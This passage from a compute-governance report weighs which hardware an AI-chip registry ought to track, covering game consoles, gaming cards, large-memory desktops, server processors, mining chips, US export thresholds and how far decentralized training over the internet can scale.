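Automatic location checks would not help much with consoles. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) describes a proposed method that estimates a chip's location from the time a signal takes to travel to reference servers and back. The method fails when a chip is switched off or disconnected. A data-center chip's failure to respond would be unusual enough to justify an inquiry, but a console is off for most of the day.

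Errors also matter less in the console registry than in the B200 registry. If 5 percent of the records were missing from each, 50,000 H100-equivalents would be untracked in either case. The missing consoles would be 2.4 million machines spread over about two million homes, whereas the 20,000 missing B200s could all be in one building, training a model.

The table also shows that the RTX 4090 needs fewer records per H100-equivalent than the H20, a data-center chip that anyone proposing a tracking system would want to include. The PlayStation 5 Pro needs about as many as the H20. The number of records therefore justifies leaving out the standard PlayStation 5, but not the Pro or the fastest gaming cards. The case for leaving those out has to rest on memory, links and ownership.

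### Game consoles as weapons and as supercomputers

Sony released the PlayStation 2 in Japan in March 2000, and in April the trade ministry restricted its export, classifying it as a general-purpose product with possible military uses. According to press reports from the time, officials feared that its fast image processing could help guide missiles. Anyone taking more than 50,000 yen's worth of the equipment abroad needed a permit. The console cost 39,800 yen, so a traveller needed a permit to take more than one.

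The officials had applied a performance threshold to a mass-market product. The PlayStation 2 was fast for its time, with a peak of about 6 billion FLOP/s, but the control had little effect. Sony launched the console in the United States that October and eventually sold about 160 million worldwide. In December 2000 an American website, citing unnamed intelligence sources, reported that Iraq had bought 4,000 of them for military purposes, but nobody confirmed the story. A permit system for single consoles could hardly have prevented such a purchase, because a buyer could have collected them from ordinary shops in dozens of countries.

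Game consoles can be linked into computing clusters. In 2003 the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois linked about 70 PlayStation 2s for about $50,000. In 2010 the US Air Force's research laboratory in Rome, New York, completed the much larger Condor Cluster, which combined about 1,700 PlayStation 3s with 168 graphics processors and 84 ordinary servers. It had a peak speed of about 500 trillion FLOP/s, roughly half of it from the consoles. The laboratory used it for radar images and pattern recognition. It put the cost at about $2 million and said that a conventional machine of the same speed would have cost at least ten times as much.

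Laboratories could use the PlayStation 3 as a cheap computer because of two decisions by Sony. The company sold early consoles for less than they cost to make, expecting to earn the money back on games, so a laboratory that bought consoles and no games got subsidised computers. Sony also let owners install another operating system, usually Linux, on which they could run any program they liked.

In April 2010, before the Air Force had finished its cluster, Sony removed that option with a software update. Sony cited security, a few months after a hacker named George Hotz had announced that he had broken the console's protections. The Air Force did not need to install the update, so it could keep using the consoles it had, but it said that broken ones would be difficult to replace. The update had done more to prevent console clusters than Japan's permits had, and it did not require a registry.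 But at the end of 2010, a group of hackers showed that Sony had made a basic mistake in the digital signatures that identify approved software, and owners were soon running their own programs again.

Current consoles are also locked, though Microsoft lets registered developers run their own programs on an Xbox in a restricted mode, and hackers have broken the protections of some older PlayStation 5 software. A regulator should assume that a determined buyer could get past the lock, but consoles no longer offer the bargain for AI work that the Air Force got. A cluster of 1,700 PlayStation 5s would equal about 35 H100s at 16 bits. The consoles would cost 850,000 dollars at 500 dollars each, and the H100s about a million at 30,000 dollars each. The consoles would also draw around 340 kilowatts, compared with 25 for the H100s, and would spend most of their time waiting for data from one another.

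The PlayStation 5 Pro somewhat weakens the case for leaving out consoles. Sony added circuits that sharpen images with a small neural network, and its designers say they can perform 300 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Fewer than seven of these consoles match an H100 on that measure. They would still make a poor cluster, because each has only 16 gigabytes of memory and an ordinary network port. But console makers are now adding circuits for the same kind of arithmetic that AI chips perform, so a decision to exclude consoles based only on their speed might not hold for the next generation.

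### Gaming cards and the data-center line

Gaming cards are much more like AI chips than consoles are. Owners can run any software on them, and Nvidia's programming tools work on both its gaming cards and its AI chips. US export rules still have to distinguish between gaming cards and AI chips, because a ban on every fast graphics card would affect millions of gamers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the October 2022 chip controls with thresholds that combined total processing performance (TPP) with "performance density", which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The density measure stops a buyer from replacing one large banned chip with several small, efficient ones. Chips not designed or marketed for data centers were exempt unless their TPP reached 4,800.

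The RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,285, so the controls applied to it. An exception allowed sellers to send such consumer cards to China after notifying the bureau, but Nvidia stopped selling the card there. At the end of 2023 it introduced the RTX 4090 D, a version for China with a TPP of about 4,708, which is 11 percent lower and just under the limit.

Below 4,800, the treatment of a chip depends on how its maker sells it. Mast (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a proposal by a Florida congressman to tighten chip exports, follows the same principle. It would cover a chip that meets any of these conditions:

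- a TPP of at least 4,800;
- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6;
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 3.2;
- memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, interconnect bandwidth of at least 1,100, or a sum of the two of at least 1,700.

It would then exempt every product, however fast, that its maker neither designed nor marketed for data centers. Applying these conditions to the manufacturers' published figures shows how much the exemption changes which products would be tracked.

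| Chip or device | Approximate TPP | Meets a technical condition | Covered after the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,830 | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,370 | Yes, for its memory bandwidth | Yes |
| Nvidia L4 data-center card | 1,940 | Yes | Yes |
| RTX 4070 gaming card | 1,860 | Yes | No |
| RTX 4090 gaming card | 5,285 | Yes | No |
| PlayStation 5 Pro | 2,400 | Yes | No |
| PlayStation 5 | 330 | No | No |

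Nvidia builds the L4 and the RTX 4070 from the same chip design but sells the L4 for data centers and the RTX 4070 for gaming. Under this proposal, licensing officers would be told about the L4 but not the RTX 4070. The PlayStation 5 Pro also meets the conditions, so without the exemption for gaming hardware, the United States would be controlling exports of a game console, as Japan did with the PlayStation 2 in 2000.

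The bandwidth conditions improve on speed alone. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay just below the performance thresholds, but its memory bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes per second is nearly three times the limit in Mast's text. The RTX 4090 has more than twice the H20's arithmetic speed but only about a quarter of its memory and memory bandwidth. It also has no dedicated links to other cards, so it can exchange only 64 gigabytes per second with them through its slot in the computer, compared with the H20's 900. Bandwidth, rather than arithmetic speed, is the sound technical reason for treating the two chips differently.

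The RTX 4090's rating also overstates its usual speed in training. The card reaches full speed only when it adds up its results in 16 bits, which reduces accuracy. Training usually needs 32 bits for that step, which halves the card's speed, so it takes six cards rather than three to match an H100.

The export cutoffs have changed more than once, for reasons that had little to do with monitoring. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China and Macau. Legal 500's list of changes in the November rule includes none specific to gaming cards, so the distinction from 2023 appears to remain in force. A registry should probably have its own definition of which chips to track, because if it borrowed the export threshold, a trade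 deal could remove chips from the record that were still just as useful for AI.

There is evidence that people collect gaming cards for AI work, but not enough to count the cards. After the 2023 rule, hardware news sites published photographs of Chinese workshops rebuilding RTX 4090s with flatter coolers so that several would fit side by side in a server. Chinese sellers later offered RTX 4090s with 48 gigabytes of memory, double the original amount. Online marketplaces openly rent out gaming cards by the hour. Nvidia's licence for its gaming drivers has banned most data-center use for years, but these businesses evidently don't treat that as a serious obstacle.

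The November rule has a gap here because it requires a licence only for shipments of covered GPUs, and the RTX 4090 D is below the threshold for a consumer card. About 2,550 of these cards would total 12 million TPP, and apparently none of the shipments would need a licence. The cards would be awkward to use together for training, but they could serve many users with any model small enough to fit on one or two cards.

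Tracking every gaming card would fail because nearly all of them are in households that own only one. Tracking bulk purchases is more promising. A rule could require sellers to report any customer who buys, say, 50 cards of the RTX 4090's class in a year, which is roughly equivalent to the draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100s. For the slower RTX 4060, the equivalent is 264 cards, about the number in a very large internet café, so some reports would concern ordinary businesses.

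Buyers could split their orders between shops or buy second-hand. The November rule addresses a similar problem by adding up the computing power of "linked data centers", and a rule on gaming cards could likewise combine the orders of related companies. A patient buyer could still pay cash for used cards, but a cluster of several thousand cards would take longer and cost more to assemble, and ordinary gamers would not be affected.

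### Phones, laptops and large-memory desktops

AI processors in phones and laptops run small models for tasks such as transcribing speech. Microsoft requires 40 trillion operations per second for the laptops it certifies as "Copilot+ PCs", so about 50 of them together match an H100's rated speed. Phones and laptops overheat if they run at full speed for long, have little memory, and move between networks. They are weaker candidates for tracking than gaming cards by every criterion except total numbers. Almost everyone has one, so a registry would list most of the world's adults. Bulk purchases would not be informative either, since any large employer buys laptops by the thousand.

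Desktop machines with large shared memory are a newer and harder case. The graphics card in an ordinary computer has its own small, fast memory, but in these machines the main processor and the graphics circuits share one large pool. TechInsights' *Technical Report* (2026) describes Nvidia's DGX Spark, introduced in October 2025, as a compact workstation that runs AI tasks locally, without access to data-center servers. It has 128 gigabytes of memory and cost about 4,000 dollars at launch. In 2025 Apple sold a desktop, the Mac Studio, with up to 512 gigabytes, enough to hold a compressed version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. That version would otherwise need at least five H100s.

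Desktop machines such as the Spark are much weaker at arithmetic than at holding models. It takes eight or more Sparks to match the arithmetic of one H100, and the Spark's memory delivers 273 gigabytes per second, against more than 3,000 for the H100. These machines can run a large model for one person or a small office, but training one would take an enormous number of them. A regulator concerned with training could leave them out for now, but they matter a great deal for limiting who can run a dangerous model that has already leaked. The export definitions would not help with that, because these machines are sold for desktop use. Their ports are fast enough to link a few together, and a buyer who wants hundreds is probably building a larger system. It is therefore reasonable to monitor bulk purchases, which would cost little as long as the machines remain a niche product.

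### Server processors and supercomputers

Server processors run most of the internet. They are easier to repurpose than consoles because their owners can use them however they like and they already sit in data centers with good networks. Recent Intel models contain a small unit for multiplying matrices. With this unit, a 60-core processor running at 2 billion cycles per second can reach about 120 trillion 16-bit operations per second, one eighth the speed of an H100. Most servers in use are older or lack such a unit, and are far slower.

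Mast explicitly excludes central processors. This makes sense for export controls, because nobody who can get AI chips would choose to train a large model on hardware with a tenth of the memory bandwidth. The exclusion is less obviously right for a strict treaty. A cloud company with a million of the newer processors would have 125,000 H100-equivalents on paper, more than the 100,000 that Scher and Thiergart give as an example of the hardware for a large training run. The real speed would be much lower and the electricity bill would be conspicuous, but inspectors at such a site would still have to check what the ordinary servers were doing, and a record of each processor would not help them do that.

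Scientific supercomputers used to be a separate category. Rankings and laws measured them at 64-bit precision, which suits physics but is a poor guide to AI performance. El Capitan, the American machine that led the world ranking in late 2024, is about four times as fast as Japan's Fugaku on the 64-bit test but about twenty times as fast for AI. El Capitan has about 44,500 AMD chips that each roughly match an H100 at 8 bits, whereas Fugaku uses ordinary processors and equals only about 2,200 H100s.

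US export rules define a supercomputer as a system that reaches 100 quadrillion FLOP/s at 64 bits, or twice that at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. About 19,500 linked PlayStation 5s would meet the 32-bit condition and easily fit in that space, although at 16 bits they would match only about 400 H100s. A registry does not need a separate category for supercomputers. It can record the chips in a machine like El Capitan as AI chips. Machines built only from ordinary processors are few, expensive and usually public, so one entry per installation is enough.

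### Cryptocurrency-mining chips

Bitcoin mining machines add nothing to the world's AI computing capacity, because their chips can only calculate one fixed function, called SHA-256, and cannot multiply the tables of numbers in a neural network. They do fill large buildings, draw as much power as AI data centers, and run at full speed all day. In 2013 Forbes reported that the Bitcoin network was 256 times as fast as the 500 leading supercomputers combined, but that comparison converted the network's work into FLOP/s, and mining chips cannot perform floating-point operations. The buildings and their power connections still matter for monitoring, because an owner can replace the mining machines with AI chips.

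Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, needs more attention because its miners used graphics cards. It stopped using mining in September 2022, so the cards could no longer mine it. Until then, the network had been performing about 900 trillion mining calculations per second. A mid-range RTX 3070 could do about 60 million, so the miners had the equivalent of up to 15 million such cards, which have the 16-bit computing power of somewhat more than a million H100s. Specialised machines did some of the work, so the true number of cards was lower, but their combined computing power on paper was probably still greater than that of all the AI chips that Nvidia and Google sold between the start of 2022 and March 2023. Epoch AI estimates those sales at about 400,000 H100-equivalents.

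This was close to a natural experiment, because a vast amount of unregistered computing power came up for sale at once, at falling prices and just before the chatbot boom. There is no sign that anyone used it to train a leading model. The cards were poorly suited to training. An RTX 3070 has only 8 gigabytes of memory, and miners often connected their cards through the slowest kind of slot, since mining needs hardly any communication. Some mining companies did move into AI. CoreWeave, now a large AI cloud company, began as an Ethereum miner, but it built its AI business by buying data-center chips. The episode supports leaving small gaming cards out of a registry of individual units. It is weaker evidence about today's fastest gaming cards, which have three or four times as much memory.

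### Where the proposals set the cutoff

Data-center AI chips score well on every question in the test. They are fast, have large memories and dedicated links to other chips, and can run any AI software. Most belong to companies that already keep inventories. The main proposals all include these chips but differ on how much other hardware to include.

Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments exclude small-scale AI compute and non-AI hardware as a safeguard for privacy. They use "AI chips" to mean only high-end data-center products, so the international registry of AI chips they discuss would contain no consumer hardware.

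American legislators have arrived at a similar cutoff. A July 2025 draft on the House Rules Committee's website defined the chips to be secured by their export category and let the Commerce Secretary narrow the list to products marketed for AI data centers. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that supporters of the Chip Security Act, the bill behind the draft, answered industry complaints by insisting that they had only ever meant data-center-grade GPUs. The bill's sponsor has since written that limit into *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which would not require security mechanisms for products that their makers neither design nor market for AI data centers. The amendment would let the Commerce Secretary keep a record of each covered product's location and current user, but it would impose nothing on chips inside the United States, so the record would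 omit a large part of the world's stock.

A House committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to none in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that proposals to have the Commerce Department track AI chips were still among the bills before the Senate in mid-November.

Other officials have looked at the size of a purchase instead of the type of chip. Fudan University describes a US plan, withdrawn before publication, that would have sorted export licences by how much computing power the buyer wanted. The lowest tier reportedly covered orders of fewer than 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or the equivalent in other models. Epoch AI rates this generation at 2.5 H100s per chip, so a single order in that tier could reach almost 2,500 H100-equivalents. That limit suits trade policy,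 which has to let ordinary customers buy chips without months of paperwork. It would be far too high for a treaty, and too high for monitoring gaming cards, since it equals about 7,500 RTX 4090s.

Those who want the strictest controls have not yet settled on a cutoff. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) favour building the ability to halt advanced AI development worldwide. Their roughly 400 research questions include which compute governments would need to monitor once a halt had begun. Any cutoff would also have to fall over time as training methods improve. If it fell by a factor of three each year, the rate of improvement Scher and Thiergart use, a threshold of 750 H100s would shrink to about 28 after three years. That is equivalent to about 84 RTX 4090s, which a small business could buy today.

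The verdicts below apply to a registry for enforcing export controls or overseeing large training runs. The last column gives the development that should make a regulator reconsider each verdict.

| Hardware | Verdict | Main reason | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-center AI chips | Track each unit | Fast, well linked, few owners | Secure built-in controls that make location unimportant |
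| Scientific supercomputers | Track each AI chip; one entry per installation for the rest | Most new ones consist of AI chips | Nothing likely |
| Fast gaming cards | Track bulk purchases only | Useful in groups, but nearly all owners have one | More memory or dedicated links between cards |
| Desktops with large shared memory | Track bulk purchases only | Can run large models but are slow to train them | A policy aimed at running models rather than training them |
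| Game consoles | Leave out | Small memories, weak links, almost as many owners as consoles | Open software together with much more memory |
| Phones and laptops | Leave out | Small memories, billions of owners | Training methods that work over slow networks |
| Ordinary server processors | Leave out | Slow at AI work for their price | A treaty strict enough to cover inefficient clusters |
| Bitcoin-mining chips | Leave out | Cannot run neural networks | Nothing; the sites still matter |
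| Graphics cards from mining | Treat as gaming cards | The same hardware | The same developments as for gaming cards |

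## Whether untracked consumer devices could be used for large AI systems

A registry can safely leave out consoles, phones and single gaming cards only if nobody can combine them into a large AI system. One test is to estimate what it would take to train a model with 10^26 FLOP, the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110, on game consoles in 90 days.

### A 10^26 FLOP training run on consoles

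Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the machines would together have to perform about 1.3 × 10^19 operations per second. Dividing this by the speed one machine reaches in practice gives the number of machines needed.

In a well-run data center, an H100 reaches about 40 percent of its 16-bit peak speed, so the run needs about 32,500 of them. If a PlayStation 5 reached 10 percent of its peak over a home connection, the run would need about 6.25 million consoles. The 90 million consoles assumed earlier could therefore, in theory, support fourteen such runs at once.

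This result is misleading because it assumes that millions of machines could split the work and each do its share independently. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 2 bytes per weight, takes up 2 terabytes. A PlayStation 5 has 16 gigabytes of memory, so storing one copy takes 125 consoles. Training also requires storing a current correction for each weight and running averages of earlier corrections, which usually brings the total to about 16 bytes per weight. One working copy would then fill the memory of a thousand consoles, leaving no room for anything else.

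The consoles would also have to keep their copies of the model in sync. In ordinary training, each group of chips processes some text, calculates how every weight should change, and exchanges these corrections with the other groups before continuing. Sending 2 terabytes over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second takes more than nine days, so the consoles could complete fewer than ten exchanges in the 90 days, while a large run needs hundreds of thousands. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) examines DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights that was trained in about 235,000 updates. Even at 60 megabits per second, which Epoch AI considers typical for home uploads, each update would take eight days and the training about 5,000 years.

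Even with a perfect network, the consoles' electricity alone would cost about $400 million, assuming each draws 200 watts and electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Renting the H100s for the same period would cost about $140 million, at $2 per chip per hour.

### How training over the internet reduces communication

The figure of 5,000 years applies only to the ordinary training method, which researchers have found several ways to change. One is to exchange corrections less often. In DiLoCo, a method published in 2023, each participant trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before sending one combined correction. Epoch AI reports that this cuts traffic by a factor of 500 with only a small loss in performance. However, the loss grows with the number of participants. Going from one participant to eight hurts performance as much as cutting training compute by a factor of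 1.5. By a rough extrapolation, 10,000 participants would need six times as much compute as a data center to get the same result.

Participants can also shorten each message by using fewer bits per number, or by sending only the largest corrections and saving the rest for later. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) combined both techniques and made the messages more than 146 times smaller.

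Neither change solves the memory problem, because each participant still has to hold the whole model. For devices with little memory, developers instead split the model into consecutive stages. Each device stores one stage, computes its part and passes the intermediate results to the next device. Doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the traffic between stages but quadruples the computation within each stage, so slow connections are less of a problem for large models than for small ones.

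This is the only approach that could work for consoles, but a trillion-weight model would need a chain of at least a thousand of them. If each transfer took 30 milliseconds, a batch of text would spend a minute in transit through the chain and back. Many batches can be in transit at the same time, which makes up for part of the delay, but every extra stage adds coordination work and another machine that someone might switch off.

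### The largest public runs

Several companies have trained models over the internet and published the details. The table's compute figures for Consilience and Covenant-72B come from a standard rule of thumb, which is to multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens (the word fragments that make up the training text) and then by six.

| Run | Weights | Training compute | Hardware | How many times larger 10^26 FLOP is |
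|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | Up to 112 H100s | 1,700 |
| Consilience (Nous Research, 2025) | 40 billion | About 3 × 10^23 FLOP | Machines of approved participants | 350 |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI, 2026) | 72 billion | About 5 × 10^23 FLOP | Up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight B200s | 210 |
| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research, 2026) | 8.6 billion | 3 × 10^22 FLOP | 330 contributed machines, mostly with gaming or workstation cards | 3,200 |

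The leading models were trained with well over 10^26 FLOP. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute behind frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year.

Covenant-72B is the best evidence that the method works. Its participants computed for 20 minutes at a time, then exchanged results in 70 seconds over connections no faster than a good home line. The model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Meta's Llama 2, a 2023 model of similar size trained on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6 percent in the same test. Consilience scored 24.2 percent, about the same as guessing, so the compute total alone doesn't show how good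 a model is.

The run is weak evidence about what home computers could do, though. Eight B200s equal about 20 H100s, so each participant's hardware exceeded the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents on its own. A registry of data-center AI chips would have covered all the machines that Lidin and colleagues required.

Pluralis Research came closer to a real test of consumer hardware with a 40-day run in May and June 2026 that anyone could apply to join (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, *Agora*, 2026). The company excluded most data-center chips to show that the system did not depend on them. Contributors needed a graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of system memory and a download speed of at least 200 megabits per second. No PlayStation or Xbox meets the memory requirements.

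Fifty-five percent of the contributed machines had RTX 4090s or RTX 5090s, Nvidia's two fastest gaming cards. The rest had workstation cards or the L40S, a data-center card that the company did allow. The median machine had a 703-megabit connection and 504 gigabytes of ordinary memory, perhaps ten times as much as a good gaming computer has, so many of these machines were probably servers rather than home computers.

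Training continued even though machines joined the network 669 times and left 607 times. When many contributors disappeared at once, the model's error rose briefly and recovered without intervention. However, Pluralis ran the first and last stages of the model entirely on its own machines and kept four of its own machines in each of the five stages between.

In its most productive period, the network's hardware had a combined peak speed equal to about 40 H100s. It worked at 63 percent of the efficiency of a data center, so about 25 H100s in one building could have matched it. To complete 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, the network would need to be about 1,400 times larger, with roughly 140,000 machines. Only 612 internet addresses applied to join. Avraham and colleagues also chose not to add machines to their slowest stage, because extra copies of the weights would have been more likely to drift apart,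 and the slower learning would have outweighed the gain in speed.

### How far these networks could grow

Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* argues that no core technical obstacle prevents volunteers from training models together. Pluralis has an interest in saying so, but Epoch AI largely agrees. Epoch AI expects developers to combine existing techniques and train much larger models, though it doubts that they can assemble enough hardware.

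The compute used in training runs over the internet grew by a factor of 600,000 between 2020 and 2025, or about twentyfold a year. If that pace and the fivefold yearly growth at the frontier both continued, the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. The two 2026 runs in the table show little sign of this, since neither exceeds the range of 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP that Epoch AI gave for the largest internet runs through 2025.

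Epoch AI estimates an upper limit from other projects that pooled computers. The largest volunteer effort was Folding@home, which simulates proteins for medical research. At its peak it reached 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, more than the 500 leading supercomputers combined. At that speed, 100 days would give about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar to the training compute of GPT-4. This estimate assumes that every machine runs at its peak speed throughout. At the 24 percent of peak that the Pluralis network averaged, the total would be about 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

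The other comparison is with Bitcoin, whose miners own equipment worth about 30 billion dollars. The same money would buy an AI data center of about a gigawatt, capable of a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Bitcoin is some evidence of how much people will invest in a shared network that pays them, but it is little evidence about consumer devices, because investors on that scale would buy AI chips, which a registry would cover.

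From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that the networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger but will not reach the frontier this decade. It also warns governments that rules relying on training happening in large data centers cannot cover models small enough for these networks to train, and that the largest size they can train is rising.

### Falling compute requirements

Consumer hardware could also become more important without growth in the networks, if the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling. The table applies the usual estimate, a threefold reduction each year, and several other rates over five years to a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today. The last two columns give the number of machines needed to finish in 90 days, assuming the same shares of peak speed as before.

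| Yearly reduction | FLOP needed after five years | H100s | PlayStation 5s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 × 10^24 | 1,000 | 200,000 |
| 3 times | 4 × 10^23 | 130 | 26,000 |
| 6 times | 1.3 × 10^22 | 4 | 800 |
| 10 times | 10^21 | Less than 1 | 60 |
| 60 times | 1.3 × 10^17 | Less than 1 | Less than 1 |

If training efficiency improves threefold a year, matching one of today's very large models in 2031 might take slightly less computation than Covenant-72B did. At sixfold a year, it might take less than half the computation used for Pluralis-8B. Groups working over the internet have already completed both of those runs, which is a much more serious challenge to leaving out consumer hardware than the console calculation.

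The result depends heavily on the yearly rate, which researchers disagree about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several estimates, including one of 3.2 (90 percent range 1.5 to 6.8) based on the falling price of running open models.

Studies of "catch-up" progress, which measure how much less compute a developer needs to match another developer's earlier results, give higher figures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) identifies newer models that matched older ones with less training compute. The compute needed fell by a factor of between 2 and 400 a year, with a median of about 10, but the paper calls this method "quite unreliable" because there are so few cases.

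The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the draft treaty, has suggested an even faster rate. Its 2025 post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* points out that the threefold estimate, from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, used data from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pre-training, the first and usually longest phase of training. The post fits a line through the most compute-efficient models of 2023 to 2025, includes the later phases of training, and estimates a 16- to 60-fold reduction per year. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who debated the post with its author, agreed that threefold is too low for catch-up progress.

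The highest of these rates is not a sound basis for a five-year projection. After five years at 60 times a year, a single H100 could train the equivalent of today's 10^26 FLOP model in about five minutes. The 2023 to 2025 data cover a period in which developers learned to train models to reason step by step, and a gain of that kind may not repeat every year. Newer models may also look better than they are because their developers tuned them to the tests.

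Applying even the threefold rate to small runs requires some large assumptions, including that better methods help small runs as much as large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested this by retraining models with older and newer methods, and found that the gains depend strongly on scale. For runs of 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better methods might have cut the computation needed by a factor of only 20, compared with the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues had estimated. Most of the gain at large scale came from the one-time switch to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and much of the rest came from another one-time change, a better balance between model size and training data.

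*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* expresses the same finding as a rate. Changes that depend on scale account for a factor of 2,700 in the 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, which leaves a factor of 2.6, or about 9 percent a year. At that rate, the 10^26 FLOP run would still need about 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP after five years. The rate is probably too low for runs of 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, which are large enough to benefit from many of the scale-dependent changes. But it is a good reason not to assume that progress measured at the frontier will transfer in full to a collection of gaming cards.

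Catching up also depends on larger developers being ahead. A small developer can copy published methods and train on the output of larger models, and its compute total doesn't include the compute used to develop those models. If governments halted frontier work, catching up would probably slow down too.

However, the table leaves out future improvements in hardware. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses a factor of 32 per decade for improvements in chips. If that rate continued for five years, about 24 chips could replace the 130 H100s in the threefold row.

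### Running a model compared with training it

Consumer devices can already run capable models. In August 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best open models that fit on a single top-end gaming card matched the leading models of six to twelve months earlier. The real gap in capability may be longer, because small models often do better on tests than in practice. It is still short enough that a registry of AI chips cannot control who uses a model after its weights are public.

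A consumer graphics card can run some models that it could not practically train. Training a model with 30 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. An RTX 4090 running at 40 percent of its usual training speed would need about 1,300 years to do this. With the weights shortened to 4 bits each, the same card can hold the finished model and write a page of text in well under a minute.

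One form of training falls between these extremes. To teach a model to reason, developers have it attempt many problems, score the attempts and adjust the weights to favour the best ones. Generating the attempts is inference, and separate machines can do it with little communication. According to Epoch AI, Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to train INTELLECT-2 from an existing model with 32 billion weights, and the machines generating attempts did four times as much computation as those adjusting the weights. Scattered hardware is therefore better suited to improving a published model than to creating one from scratch.

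*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a ban on new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that existed before the agreement. According to its commentary, 50 to 100 models have already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Many of them are openly available, and governments cannot stop people from using those open models. The paper also argues for halting development before a dangerous model exists, because controlling inference afterwards would require more invasive measures.

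### Whether governments should monitor homes

MIRI's draft ties its hardware limit to its training limits. Sixteen H100s, working at 8 bits and half their peak speed, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, above which a training run needs approval, and two years to reach the banned level of 10^24. According to the commentary, few individuals own $500,000 worth of hardware, and nobody would cross the limit by accident with "a few old gaming consoles".

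That is right when measured by speed, because it takes 770 PlayStation 5s to match 16 H100s. But the draft also covers any group of chips with more total memory than 16 H100s, which have 1,280 gigabytes. Read literally, this includes 81 PlayStation 5s in one building, or three 512-gigabyte Mac Studios, which together cost about 30,000 dollars. The treaty would therefore cover some small offices, though an annex with a narrower definition of AI chips could fix this.

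The more serious difficulty is that the draft treaty would have to keep lowering this limit as training methods improve. If they improve threefold each year, a single RTX 4090 would exceed the limit after about three and a half years, a PlayStation 5 Pro after a little over four, and a standard PlayStation 5 after six. The commentary says that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous on this trend, that it is unclear whether anyone could monitor them, and that doing so is "certainly not morally desirable" in any case.

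MIRI proposes stopping the trend by restricting research into better training methods. The draft estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, and it proposes monitoring them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. This would not affect console owners but would place a much heavier burden on a small profession. The restriction would also have to succeed almost completely, because anyone can use a method once it is published.

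The draft treaty's commentary concedes that governments could abuse these powers, but argues that an uncontrolled race is worse because it might leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. It proposes narrow authority, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards. Critics of strict AI controls argue that the controls themselves would concentrate power. Jeremy Howard, who develops open AI software, wrote in 2023 that licensing and surveillance of AI development would do so in unsustainable ways. Supporters of compute governance such as Sastry and colleagues also want to exclude personal devices, so supporters and opponents of compute monitoring disagree little about whether it should extend to homes.

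Suppose every gaming computer had software that reported suspected AI training, and that each month it wrongly flagged one machine in 10,000. With 100 million gaming cards in use, it would raise 10,000 false alarms a month. Even if it also correctly flagged a machine at each of the 612 addresses that applied to join the Pluralis run, about 94 percent of the alarms would be false. To achieve even that accuracy, the software would have to observe what people do on their own computers.

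Many researchers think consumer devices will not be used for the most capable AI systems, because these will stay in large clusters. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts before they spread training across locations. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* says they might eventually spread it because five gigawatts of electricity is hard to find in one place. But *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes a large company linking its own data centers from a community training a model over the internet. The company would still use AI chips listed in a registry, so only the community projects are relevant to consumer devices.

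A government that worries only about the most capable systems can leave consumer hardware out of the registry for as long as frontier systems keep moving further beyond what that hardware can support. Barnett and Scher warn that the need for many thousands of advanced chips could change. If the government instead worries about a fixed level of ability, it can exclude consumer hardware for only a few years to a few decades, depending on which estimate of progress is right. In that case, it would make sense to review the decision whenever a training run over the public internet reaches a new size.

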